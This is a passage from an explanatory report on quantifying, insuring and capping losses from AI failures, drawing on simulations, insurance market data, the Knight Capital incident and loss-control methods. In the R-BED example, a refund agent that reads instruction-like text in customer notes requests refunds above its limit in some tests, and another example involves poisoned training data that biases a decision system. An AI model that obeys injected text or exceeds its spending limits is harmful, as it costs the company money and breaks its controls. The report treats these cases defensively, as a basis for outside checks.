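If all three happen, the loss is between $100,000 and an assumed maximum. The company has no data on the size of such a loss, so it assumes that a loss between $100,000 and $1 million is as likely as one between $1 million and $10 million, and so on up to the maximum.

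In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a probability from each range for each simulated year and uses it to determine at random whether that step happens. If all three steps happen, the computer also picks a loss. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times and sorts the results.

The example is simple enough to solve exactly. An accident happens in 2% of years (20% × 50% × 20%). The table shows the results for three assumed maximums.

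| Assumed maximum loss (dollars) | Expected loss per year | Loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year | Loss with a 0.1% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 43,000 | 1 million | 7.9 million |
| 1 billion | 2.2 million | 10 million | 630 million |
| 100 billion | 145 million | 100 million | 50 billion |

The 0.1% loss in the last column depends mostly on the maximum, and less on the probabilities of the three steps. With a maximum of 10 million dollars, doubling the probability of every step makes an accident eight times as likely but raises the 0.1% loss by only 22%, to 9.7 million dollars. Raising the maximum tenfold makes the 0.1% loss nine times as large.

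The expected loss is still proportional to the probabilities, which are easy to get wrong by treating the steps as independent. If the same software fault disables both the daily check and the payment limit, the third step always follows the second, and the chance of an accident rises from 2% to 10% a year.

### AI Value at Risk

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) applies this kind of simulation to AI. It criticizes checklists and coloured risk matrices, which rate a risk as high or low without measuring it, and recommends giving each input a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum.

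The worked example involves an attack, but the same method would work for accidents. Criminals corrupt the data behind a decision-making system so that it favours men over women. All of the inputs are illustrative. Enríquez assumes one to ten attempts a year, with five the most likely. A successful attack costs 1,000 to 8,000 dollars in lost productivity and usually leads to fines of 4,000 to 14,000 dollars.

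Across 1,000 simulated years, the average annual loss was $55,884, and losses exceeded $87,879 in one year out of ten. A hand calculation gives nearly the same average. The inputs imply about 5.2 attempts a year, almost all successful, at an average cost of about $10,800 each, which comes to about $56,000 a year. The simulation also shows how much losses vary from year to year.

Enríquez finds the simulated results unstable at both ends, so the paper discards the lowest and highest tenths and takes the 95% quantile of the rest. It reports this figure, $81,589, as the worst annual loss at a 95% confidence level. But the 95% quantile of the middle 80% of results is only the 86% quantile of all of them, so the simulated loss exceeds $81,589 in about one year in seven, rather than the one in twenty a reader would expect.

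Discarding the top tenth of simulated results before calculating value at risk lowers it, so the measure becomes least reliable for the large losses it is meant to capture. Simulating more years would have made the upper end more stable without discarding any results.

Taken at face value, the inputs to even the full simulation allow at most ten attacks a year at 22,000 dollars each, or 220,000 dollars in total. The simulation cannot produce a lawsuit like Wolf River's, because nobody entered a loss that large.

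### Writing the scenarios first

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to find scenarios that a company might not think of and assess them before they happen. One team writes detailed stories of possible disasters, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and repeats the process with a new story.

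The template for scenario models of AI losses is an exercise from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The description specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind, so insurers could look up which of their customers were in the area.

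Such detail helps insurers estimate severity because they can see what is exposed. It helps less with frequency, since the chance of a bomb at that corner at 11 in the morning on a given Tuesday is practically zero. Underwriters would have to estimate the chance of any similar attack, and that estimate depends on how similar an attack must be to count. The Atlanta exercise avoided this problem by covering only losses.

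For an AI agent, a comparable scenario might specify which accounts the agent can reach, how much they hold, when the faulty update arrives and who is on duty then. These details would be a better basis for estimating the maximum loss in the refund example than a round number.

*Dark Speculation* argues that detailed stories can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a disaster may look less likely once somebody has to explain every step. Its mathematics assumes that the average loss per disaster is finite, which may not be true if the losses are as heavy-tailed as those in the nuclear and cyber records.

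### How 100 billion dollars could become trillions

The estimated loss in a scenario also depends on whose losses are counted. Trout and colleagues describe an AI disaster that causes roughly 100 billion dollars of direct damage and reduces US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. The additional loss occurs because insurers suddenly stop covering AI, companies stop adopting it, regulators tighten restrictions and investors withdraw. These reactions can reinforce one another, because a company may refuse to use a system it cannot insure, and investors may then abandon the developer.

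Their main precedent is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism from their policies, which left many borrowers unable to meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans. Major construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in.

This precedent is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the size. In 2026 dollars, Trout and colleagues put the direct loss of life and property at about $56 billion and the total, including lost output, at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times the direct loss. Turning $100 billion into even $2 trillion would take a factor of 20.

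Trout and colleagues give reasons why AI could be worse. They write that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since the launch of ChatGPT. They also cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise US output by up to 5.4% over ten years. If that gain arrived evenly and a disaster wiped it out for the first five years, the loss would be a little over 2 trillion dollars. Stalled adoption could therefore account for most of the scenario's low-end loss, but only if adoption stopped completely.

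The trillion-dollar figures come from a comparison with studies of cyber catastrophes, so they are best read as a stress scenario with no probability attached. Two correct estimates of the same disaster can also differ widely, depending on which losses they count. Manifold's question about billion-dollar AI incidents excludes losses from damaged reputations, such as falling share prices, so its traders might record this disaster as 100 billion dollars while an economist might record it as 3 trillion.

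### Unlisted scenarios and false precision

A scenario model leaves out accidents nobody thought of, much as some nuclear safety assessments left out floods. A company that estimates ten scenarios perfectly will still get too low a total if an eleventh is possible. It can add an entry for "anything else", which would serve the same purpose as the heavy part of a lookalike distribution. But it would then have to guess the maximum loss for an accident it cannot describe.

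The company can partly check its list of scenarios by comparing it with the serious failures that occur each year. If three out of ten failures match no scenario, the list probably covers only about 70% of failures, and the company can raise its frequency estimate accordingly. This check does little to help estimate severity, because the missing scenarios may include the worst ones.

Precise figures can also give false confidence. Enríquez's figure of 81,589 dollars looks like a measurement, but it comes from guesses such as five attacks a year. A manager who sees only that figure might set aside the money and consider the matter settled. Reporting "roughly 80,000 dollars, if no attack costs more than 22,000" would be much harder to misread.

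The best argument for scenario models is that other people can check their assumptions. Enríquez published the inputs and cut-off points, so any reader can calculate that the 95% figure is actually an 86% figure. Nobody could check a committee's rating of "medium" this way. The Delphi study is also harder to check, even though its data are public, because two experts who both answered 10% may have imagined different disasters.

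Explicit assumptions also make it easier to resolve disagreements. If one team puts the refund agent's 0.1% loss at 7.9 million dollars and another puts it at 630 million, comparing their inputs may show that they agree on all three steps but not on the maximum. They can then check how much money the agent can reach instead of arguing about probabilities.

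## What insurers' terms reveal

Unlike people who answer surveys about AI risk, an insurer that underestimates a loss has to pay for it, so insurers' terms are useful evidence about the size of AI failures. In the nuclear industry, insurers' early estimate of serious accidents was at least as good as the government's. But premiums also cover expenses, profit and the cost of keeping money in reserve, so they aren't pure forecasts. An insurer may also refuse to cover a risk simply because it can't tell how large the risk is.

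### What insurers cover and exclude

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Its policy for AI errors has a maximum limit of $50 million, according to a spokesman cited by Hindustan Times. Among the newer specialists, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also offers up to $50 million, and Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.

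The largest developers want far more cover. OpenAI had reportedly found only about $300 million of cover for AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The head of Testudo, another specialist insurer, told reporters that the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it isn't available anywhere.

Other insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. On 1 January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard policy forms that the data company Verisk writes for US insurers. Verisk is considering more, including one for AI agents. AIG and Chubb can already use the existing exclusions, but this is weak evidence of AIG's view of the risk, since its spokesman said it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. W. R. Berkley went further and wrote its own "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds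 of liability policy. According to CSIS, a think tank in Washington, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests.

Most policies still neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. Trout and colleagues give the same share for AI agents, but several of them work for Aon, so the two figures may not be independent. Insurers did not include AI losses when they set the premiums for these policies, so if Aon is right, the premiums for over 90% of insured AI risk contain no information about how large the losses could be.

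*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 products, standard policies and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the possible combinations. About 53% of these positions were offers of cover, 28% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. The figures come from advertising and public filings, not signed contracts, so Leung and colleagues treat the 53% as an upper bound. The figures also count small and large products equally.

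Insurers' coverage bears little relation to which AI failures happen most often. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their threats with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may be easier to insure because a company can measure accuracy and agree in advance on what counts as a failure.

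### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (IT Masters Mag, *IPO de Anthropic*). In the filing, it warned that any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and warned that it might be unable to buy some kinds of cover at all (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

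The warning is weak evidence about size, because it includes neither an amount nor a probability. Companies that sell shares also have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, and an expert on share offerings told CBS News that long lists are common. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers most of the text in such filings boilerplate and thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger.

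Anthropic's own contracts may be more informative. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Insurers that sell AI cover limit their payouts, so a company with such indemnities can owe far more than its insurance will pay.

### Pooling 1,000 policies

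Insurers rely on pooling: they collect premiums from many customers to pay for the losses of a few. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million. The table compares customers whose losses are independent with customers who all use the same model and lose money only when it fails.

| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---:|---:|
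| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that claims exceed $20 million | 0.15% | 1% |
| Claims in the worst year | rarely above $21 million | $1 billion |

If customers' losses are independent, an insurer that keeps $20 million available can expect to run short about once in 670 years. If all customers share one model, the insurer will probably collect premiums for decades and then owe $1 billion. To be sure of paying that, it needs to hold $1 million for every policy, as much as each customer would need to hold without insurance.

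A larger pool helps only if losses are independent. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) explains, for software subscriptions, that the total then varies less relative to its mean, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of customers. To cover 99% of years, an insurer needs about $8,000 per policy on top of expected claims if it has 1,000 independent policies, but only $2,400 if it has 10,000. If the policyholders all use the same model, the amount per policy stays the same however many policies the insurer sells.

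The real market, in which three providers supply over 80% of AI deployments, is between these extremes. If each of the three supplied 267 of the 1,000 customers, and each had a 1% chance a year of a failure that affected all its customers, the insurer would face a loss of at least $267 million about once in 34 years. Real failures may affect only some of a provider's customers, but an insurer can't easily predict which ones.

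Even a very unlikely shared failure can dominate the risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* derives how much the average claim per policy still varies from year to year when the pool is very large:

standard deviation = √(q × (1 − q)) × (average claim in a bad year − average claim in a normal year)

If q, the chance of a shared failure, is 0.1%, and the average claim per policy is $1 million in a year with a shared failure and $10,000 in other years, the standard deviation of that average is about $31,000. With a million independent policies like those in the table, it would be about $100.

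Insurers already cover hurricanes, which also damage many properties at once. But a hurricane has a limited area and a measurable strength, so an insurer can balance policies in Florida against policies in Canada. A faulty model update can reach both places on the same day. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses of many insured companies from such a failure. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by model providers for now. They add that insurers can enforce this exclusion only if customers keep logs detailed enough to trace an error to the provider.

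### When independent losses defeat pooling

Pooling can fail even if losses are independent. For the average loss among n customers to exceed x, their total loss must exceed n × x. If losses have a heavy tail and x is large, the usual cause is a single customer who loses that much alone. For Pareto losses that start at m, this gives

P(average of n losses > x) ≈ n × (n × x/m)^(−alpha) = n^(1 − alpha) × (x/m)^(−alpha)

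Pooling therefore multiplies one customer's chance of a loss above x by n^(1 − alpha). This factor falls as n grows if alpha is above 1 and rises if alpha is below 1. The table shows the effect when each customer has one loss a year of at least $1,000.

| alpha | Chance that one customer's loss exceeds $10 million | Chance that the average of 1,000 losses exceeds $10 million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 0.0001% | 0.000003% |
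| 1.0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 0.16% | 1.3% |

At alpha 0.7, an insurer that holds $10 million per customer is eight times as likely to run out of money with 1,000 customers as with one. Each new customer brings another chance of a loss large enough to use up everyone's reserves.

A policy limit solves this problem for the insurer. If the insurer pays at most $25 million per loss, its average payment at alpha 0.7 is about $67,000, and pooling enough independent policies works again. But the limit doesn't cap the harm. If a company with $25 million of cover deploys an agent that does $200 million of damage to others, the company may still owe them $175 million. If the company goes bankrupt, the people it harmed bear most of the loss.

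### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but few exist for AI. Leung and colleagues found no published loss record for any of the AI products they studied. Munich Re has the longest history but doesn't publish losses for this type of policy.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set prices by starting from test scores and usage data, adjusting for the system's permissions, safeguards and industry, and adding a charge for correlated losses. Suppose a refund agent makes a costly mistake in 20 of 10,000 simulated refunds and handles 50,000 real ones a year. The insurer should expect about 100 mistakes a year. If the agent can pay out at most $500 per refund, those mistakes will cost at most about $50,000. With the same test score but a limit of $50,000 per refund, they could cost up to about $5 million.

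CSIS describes a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated before insuring its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI. But insurers can't test a model without access to it. Pocock, writing for the broker Gallagher, raises this problem in discussing Mythos, which Anthropic at first released only to selected users.

### The trace-economic model

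*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes a more detailed method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of an agent's actions during a task. The method prices each combination of customer, task and trace separately, because deleting a file may be harmless in a test folder and ruinous in a bank's payment system.

The method sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying. It scores the action for how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly any loss could be traced to it. The score for irreversibility multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. The method then combines the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim:

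expected claim = p × v × (1 − r) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here p is the chance of a claim, v reflects how well the evidence ties the loss to the agent, and r is the share the customer agrees to bear. S is the loss, D is the deductible (the amount the customer pays first) and C is the policy limit. The premium adds a margin for costs and a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of claims.

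Suppose p is 1%, v is 0.8, r is 10%, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $1 million. If the loss is equally likely to be $60,000 or $2 million, the insurer pays $50,000 or $1 million, and the expected claim is $3,780. If the larger loss were $200 million, the expected claim would still be $3,780. An insurer can therefore price a policy with a low limit quite accurately without knowing how bad the worst failure could be.

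In simulated tasks, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 for charging every user of a product the same price. The comparison favors the method, because the correct prices in the simulation came from the same kind of rules as the method's estimates. Experts checked 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295 without changes, which shows only that the rules are reasonable. The dollar amounts are based on 31 public cases instead of insurers' claims data, and the paper warns against treating its results as final rates.

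The method was more useful for deciding which actions a person should check. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, targeted checks reduced the estimated average of the worst 5% of claims by 72%. The method checked 18.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers providing the same protection. Because a premium changes only who pays for a loss, accurate prices alone didn't reduce these losses.

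Accurate prices did not reliably keep the insurer solvent either. Even with the highest charge for extreme losses that was tested, premiums covered claims and costs only 79.8% of the time, and the higher prices drove some customers away. The method also applies only to agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent can act in so many ways that an insurer can't collect enough comparable traces.

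### A dangerous tail or a young market

Limits of $25 million to $50 million could mean that insurers fear very large losses, or only that they have little experience with AI. CSIS calls the problem structural. It cites the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. Generative AI failed three of them, because the maximum loss and the loss frequency are unclear and insurers know too little about how their customers use AI. But CSIS considers the lack of information the most basic of these failures and expects the others to become easier to fix once insurers can see what their customers are doing, so its argument leaves room for limits to rise.

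The history of cyber insurance also suggests that the AI insurance market is still young. Semafor reports that insurers lost heavily on cyber policies in the 2010s because they had little past data, then raised premiums, narrowed cover and built better models. Trout and colleagues think that AI cover for a single company could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But a market can mature without covering most of the harm. They report that the average breach at a company with cyber insurance leaves 72% of the loss uninsured.

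Some critics call insurers' warnings about AI a campaign to sell new products. Rivals and White House officials similarly accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to slow its competitors, according to Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?*. A sales motive could explain why specialist insurers describe the danger in dramatic terms, but it doesn't easily explain why more than 60 insurers asked to exclude AI from policies they already sell. An insurer could exclude AI from a general policy and sell the cover back separately, but few of these insurers appear among the sellers of dedicated AI policies that Leung and colleagues list. Brokers have interests too. Marsh, which earns money by arranging cover, has called AI exclusions a "backward step" and plans to advise clients to look elsewhere if insurers impose them.

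The two explanations probably apply to different failures. Leung and colleagues judge that invented answers and model drift meet all of their conditions for insurability, so low limits on these risks plausibly reflect inexperience. A failure at a major model provider doesn't meet the conditions, because the losses are not independent and have no clear maximum. A limit of $50 million is small for one customer of Munich Re, but if 1,000 customers claimed that much at once, the total would be $50 billion. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for larger catastrophes.

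Premiums would reveal more than limits do. In the earlier example with losses of at least $1,000, raising the limit from $25 million to $50 million increases the expected payment by 24% at alpha 0.7, but by only about 0.1% at alpha 1.5. An insurer's prices for several limits would therefore roughly show the tail it assumes, after allowing for costs and reserves. Specialist insurers rarely publish such prices. Leung and colleagues suggest watching whether insurers add separate limits or exclusions for failures at model providers, which would show that they are especially worried about correlated losses.

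CSIS makes four proposals to expand cover, one of which is the federal incident database. It also wants state and federal officials to work together on exclusions before the current wording becomes standard. It wants governments to license independent organisations to verify how companies control their AI systems, so that insurers don't have to rely on customers' own descriptions. Finally, it suggests preparing a government backstop for catastrophic correlated losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that limits nuclear operators' liability and spreads the cost of a large accident across the industry. Like a policy limit, a backstop would settle in advance who pays for a disaster, but it wouldn't reduce the damage.

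## Limiting the loss without forecasting it

Unlike insurance, a loss cap makes the failure itself smaller. A company can set one without knowing alpha, so caps are most useful where forecasts of the tail are least reliable.

### Changing the payoff

Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, sorts decisions by whether the distribution's tail is thin or heavy, and by whether the outcome depends only on an event happening or also on its size. Where tails are heavy and size matters, he advises against trusting any model of remote events. He argues that people can often change the payoff, meaning how much they lose in a large event, even though they can't change the distribution. Capping the loss fixes the worst case even if the forecast is wrong.

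His evidence comes from about 40 financial variables, such as exchange rates and commodity prices. Estimates of their tail exponents were off by more than 1 on average, and even a smaller change in the exponent could multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten. AI mistakes may behave differently from prices, but they also lack the decades of daily records that prices have.

With a high cap, the mean loss still depends on alpha, as the earlier Pareto examples showed. A low cap largely removes this dependence. If every failure costs at least $1,000 and the cap is $10,000, the mean under a Pareto law is about $2,400 at alpha 1.5 and $4,300 at alpha 0.7, which is less than twice as much. With a cap of $1 billion, the mean at alpha 0.7 would be about 70 times the mean at alpha 1.5. Taleb notes that a cap in catastrophe insurance can be so high that the result still depends on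 the distribution.

Limits can get in the way of useful work. For example, a refund agent might handle 50,000 refunds a year and have to pass every refund above $500 to an employee. If 2% of refunds exceed that amount and each of those takes $15 of staff time, the limit costs $15,000 a year. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* that limits based on average risk can obstruct normal tasks, and they propose a single risk budget for all the steps of a task.

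Choosing the limit also requires an estimate, but the company can estimate the staff time from thousands of ordinary refunds, and its accounts show how large a loss it could survive. It needs to estimate the tail only to work out whether the cap is worth its cost. Taleb accepts that a company may overpay for safety, and compares spare capacity to a financial option that costs money but may be necessary for survival.

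### A bound from four numbers

For an agent that repeats the same kind of action, a simple bound is

loss ≤ value per action × actions per minute × minutes until stopped × number of copies

If an agent can pay out $500 at a time, makes 20 payments a minute and runs for 30 minutes before somebody stops it, it can lose at most $300,000. If 1,000 copies have the same fault, they can lose $300 million. But if all the copies draw on one account that holds $1 million and cannot be overdrawn, they can pay out at most $1 million in total.

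A shared cap works only if the system checks it before each payment. If the copies report their spending once a minute, they can pay out $10 million between two reports.

The bound contains no probabilities, so it can't show whether a $300,000 loss is likely. One of its four numbers may also be a forecast. A company can fix the value per action, the rate and the number of copies in advance, but the time until somebody stops the agent depends on when they notice the fault. If the fault starts on a Friday evening and nobody looks for 60 hours, a single copy can lose $36 million. A cap on total spending is safer because it limits the loss even if nobody is watching.

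### Limits, delays and stops

Spending and permission limits reduce the value per action. An instruction telling the model not to exceed $500 is a weak limit, because the model may be the part that fails. *R-BED* therefore requires a mechanism outside the model. In its worked example, which uses invented figures, a refund agent reads customer notes containing text that looks like instructions. In 3 of 20 tests, the agent requests a refund above its limit. The company then adds a separate server that checks every refund. The agent makes bad requests no less often, but the server prevents the loss in the test by blocking all 60 forced attempts. A test of that size can't rule out that up to 6% would still get through.

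A limit on each payment does little to cap the total loss if the agent can make thousands of small payments, so companies also need rate limits. A limit of 20 payments a minute will rarely affect an agent that normally makes five. But a wave of cancelled flights could push legitimate demand above 20, and customers would have to wait just when they most need refunds.

Making actions reversible can prevent a loss even after the agent has acted. If the company holds each refund for an hour before sending the money, and discovers the fault within 30 minutes, it can cancel every wrong payment. Only the minutes beyond the hold count towards the bound. *R-BED* sorts an agent's actions into four classes:

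- actions with no outside effect
- actions that the system can reverse automatically
- actions that take effort or compensation to reverse
- irreversible actions

The company then decides which classes need a person's approval. Approval is useful only if reviewers catch mistakes, so *R-BED* gives credit for it only after testers have planted errors in a realistic workload and measured how many the reviewers find.

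Automatic stops reduce the time a fault can run. To prevent harm, a stop has to detect the failure, act in time and contain the damage, so even an excellent alarm doesn't help if nobody can act on it. If a stop detects 90% of failures, acts in time on 80% of those it detects, and contains the damage in 95% of the cases where it acts in time, it prevents harm in about 68% of all failures.

### Staged release

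In a staged release, exposure grows as evidence accumulates. After n uses without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The next n uses should therefore produce at most about three failures on average. If the loss from each failure is capped at $500, the expected loss over those uses is at most about $1,500.

If a company keeps doubling its total number of uses, this bound stays at $1,500 for every stage, and the total grows from 1,000 to about a million in ten doublings. If the company increases the total tenfold instead, the next stage has 9n uses and the bound rises to $13,500. Faster growth saves time, but the company takes a larger risk on the same evidence.

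The calculation assumes independent failures and an unchanged system. It also controls only the number of failures, and a single irreversible failure can be intolerable. In the *R-BED* example, the company gives the agent 5% of support tickets for 30 days. *R-BED* treats the 5% as a limit on scale only, and relies on separate server checks to stop oversized refunds and disclosures of customers' data.

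### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in ordinary trading software. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, but did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on its eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and no second person at Knight checked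 the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders that were already complete. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which made them run Power Peg too. In all, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

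Knight had installed the new code in stages, but its exposure did not increase gradually, because the trading programme that needed the code began only on 1 August, when all eight servers were taking live orders.

The average loss was about $115 per trade, so a limit on the size of each trade would have done little to reduce the total loss. The software made around 89,000 trades a minute, and nothing stopped it automatically.

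The account where Knight's unwanted trades collected had a $2 million position limit that could have helped, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders. Staff had to watch the positions on a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

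If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At the same percentage, a stop at $2 million would have limited the loss to roughly $140,000. This estimate is rough, and such a strict stop might have interrupted legitimate trading because the account also held positions from other sources.

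The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving its software with those entering it, had no company-wide limit that could block orders automatically, and gave staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

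Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem but didn't review its broader protections against mistaken orders. The August loss was about 60 times as large, so the earlier loss would have been a poor guide to how much Knight could lose.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The trading loss nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

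### Assuming that protections fail

Property insurers avoid Knight's mistake by estimating losses on the assumption that some or all protections fail. *6 Fire Loss Scenarios to Review Before It's Too Late* (Korn, 2018) describes the main estimates. The normal loss expectancy assumes that all fire protection works. The probable maximum loss usually assumes that one sprinkler system is out of action, perhaps because somebody closed a valve. The maximum foreseeable loss assumes that no sprinklers work, the fire brigade doesn't come and the building contains as much combustible material as it ever does. Only a substantial fire wall, a wide gap between buildings or a lack of fuel can then stop the fire.

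The table applies the same idea to the refund agent, with 20 payments a minute of up to $500 each. The account balance is an assumption.

| Estimate | What stops the agent | Largest loss |
|---|---|---:|
| Normal loss expectancy | an automatic stop after one minute | $10,000 |
| Probable maximum loss | an employee after 30 minutes, because the automatic stop fails | $300,000 |
| Maximum foreseeable loss | an empty bank account, because every other limit fails | $2 million |

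The agent's separate bank account acts like a fire wall in a building, because it limits the loss even if the agent's software fails and nobody reacts. If the agent could also draw on the company's main account, the maximum foreseeable loss would be the combined balance of both accounts.

Terms vary between insurers, so a company has to check which protections an estimate is based on. MyNewMarkets, an insurance trade site, uses "maximum possible loss" for the destruction of a whole building and its contents. Its "maximum probable loss" is smaller for buildings with better protection. Korn notes that for a wooden building without sprinklers, all the estimates can equal the full value. Similarly, if an AI agent has wide permissions and no outside limits, its probable loss can be as large as its maximum possible loss.

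According to Korn, insurers of well-protected buildings tend to use the maximum foreseeable loss because they offer more cover per building and so have more to lose. But even this estimate excludes extraordinary events, such as a plane crashing into the building.

### Stress scenarios in place of tail figures

*R-BED*, which Vishal Srivastava published in November 2026, applies similar caution to AI. It allows a company to report a value at risk or an expected shortfall only if the company has a loss distribution it can defend. Otherwise the company must report stress scenarios and bounds. Every system with authority to act at scale needs at least one stress scenario. Without one, *R-BED* classes the company's claim that it could withstand such a loss as "unresolved", even if the expected loss is low.

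The bounds are deliberately pessimistic. Suppose one control fails in 10% of cases and another in 20%. If the failures are independent, both controls fail in 2% of cases. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* uses 10%, the highest possible rate.

*R-BED* also uses cautious estimates for small tests. In a hypothetical test, failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 cases with a control switched off and in 1 of 80 with it on. Judging by the raw rates, the control appears to prevent about 96% of the harm. *R-BED* instead compares the upper bound on the harm rate with the control on to the lower bound with it off, which supports a reduction of only 59%.

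In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), Taleb calls scenario analysis and stress testing a "sucker's method" because people usually base the scenarios on past events or on a theory that merely sounds sensible. In his data, large past losses did not predict later ones. This objection has less force against a scenario based on what a system has permission to do. The refund agent can empty a $2 million account whether or not any agent has done so before, though somebody still has to notice that it has access to the account.

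Srivastava states that no part of *R-BED* has been empirically validated. Its rules check whether a company's records are complete, and a company with complete records can still have an unsafe system.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses past cases to decide how strict a system must be to keep its average loss below a target. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove that the method works if the loss on a single case cannot exceed a known maximum B and if making the system stricter never increases the loss on any case. The strictest setting must also keep every loss within the target. The past cases and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the next case is as likely as any other to be the worst of the group.

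The method picks the least strict setting that satisfies

(total loss on n past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

Suppose a company has 999 past refund requests with known correct answers. A mistake costs at most $500, and the company wants to lose no more than $2 per request on average. The total loss on the past requests can then be at most $1,500, which equals three $500 mistakes. The company might stay within this limit by sending more of the doubtful requests to an employee.

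The formula uses B, the largest possible loss, because the loss on the next case is unknown. If the company knew that loss, it could choose a setting that kept the average loss over all 1,000 cases within the target. By exchangeability, the next case's expected loss would equal that average. Using B instead gives a setting at least as strict, which cannot increase the loss.

The method depends heavily on the cap, and the theorem gives no guarantee without one. If one mistake could cost $100,000, the left side of the formula would be at least $100 even if the agent had made no mistakes in 999 cases. No setting would satisfy the formula, so the company would have to use the strictest one, such as sending every request to an employee. It would need at least 49,999 past cases to have any chance of meeting the $2 target.

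Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee limits only the average loss. An average of $2 allows a loss of $500 in one of every 250 cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is taken over the random choice of past cases as well as the next case. A company with an unlucky sample may therefore choose a setting whose average loss is above the target.

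Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks polyps in medical images of the gut. They set a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's area on average, used 1,000 images to choose the setting and checked it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the software missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The method met its target, but if the results roughly followed a normal curve, the software missed more than 10% in around 45% of the splits. Meeting the target on average also doesn't limit the error for a single patient, whose polyp the software might miss completely.

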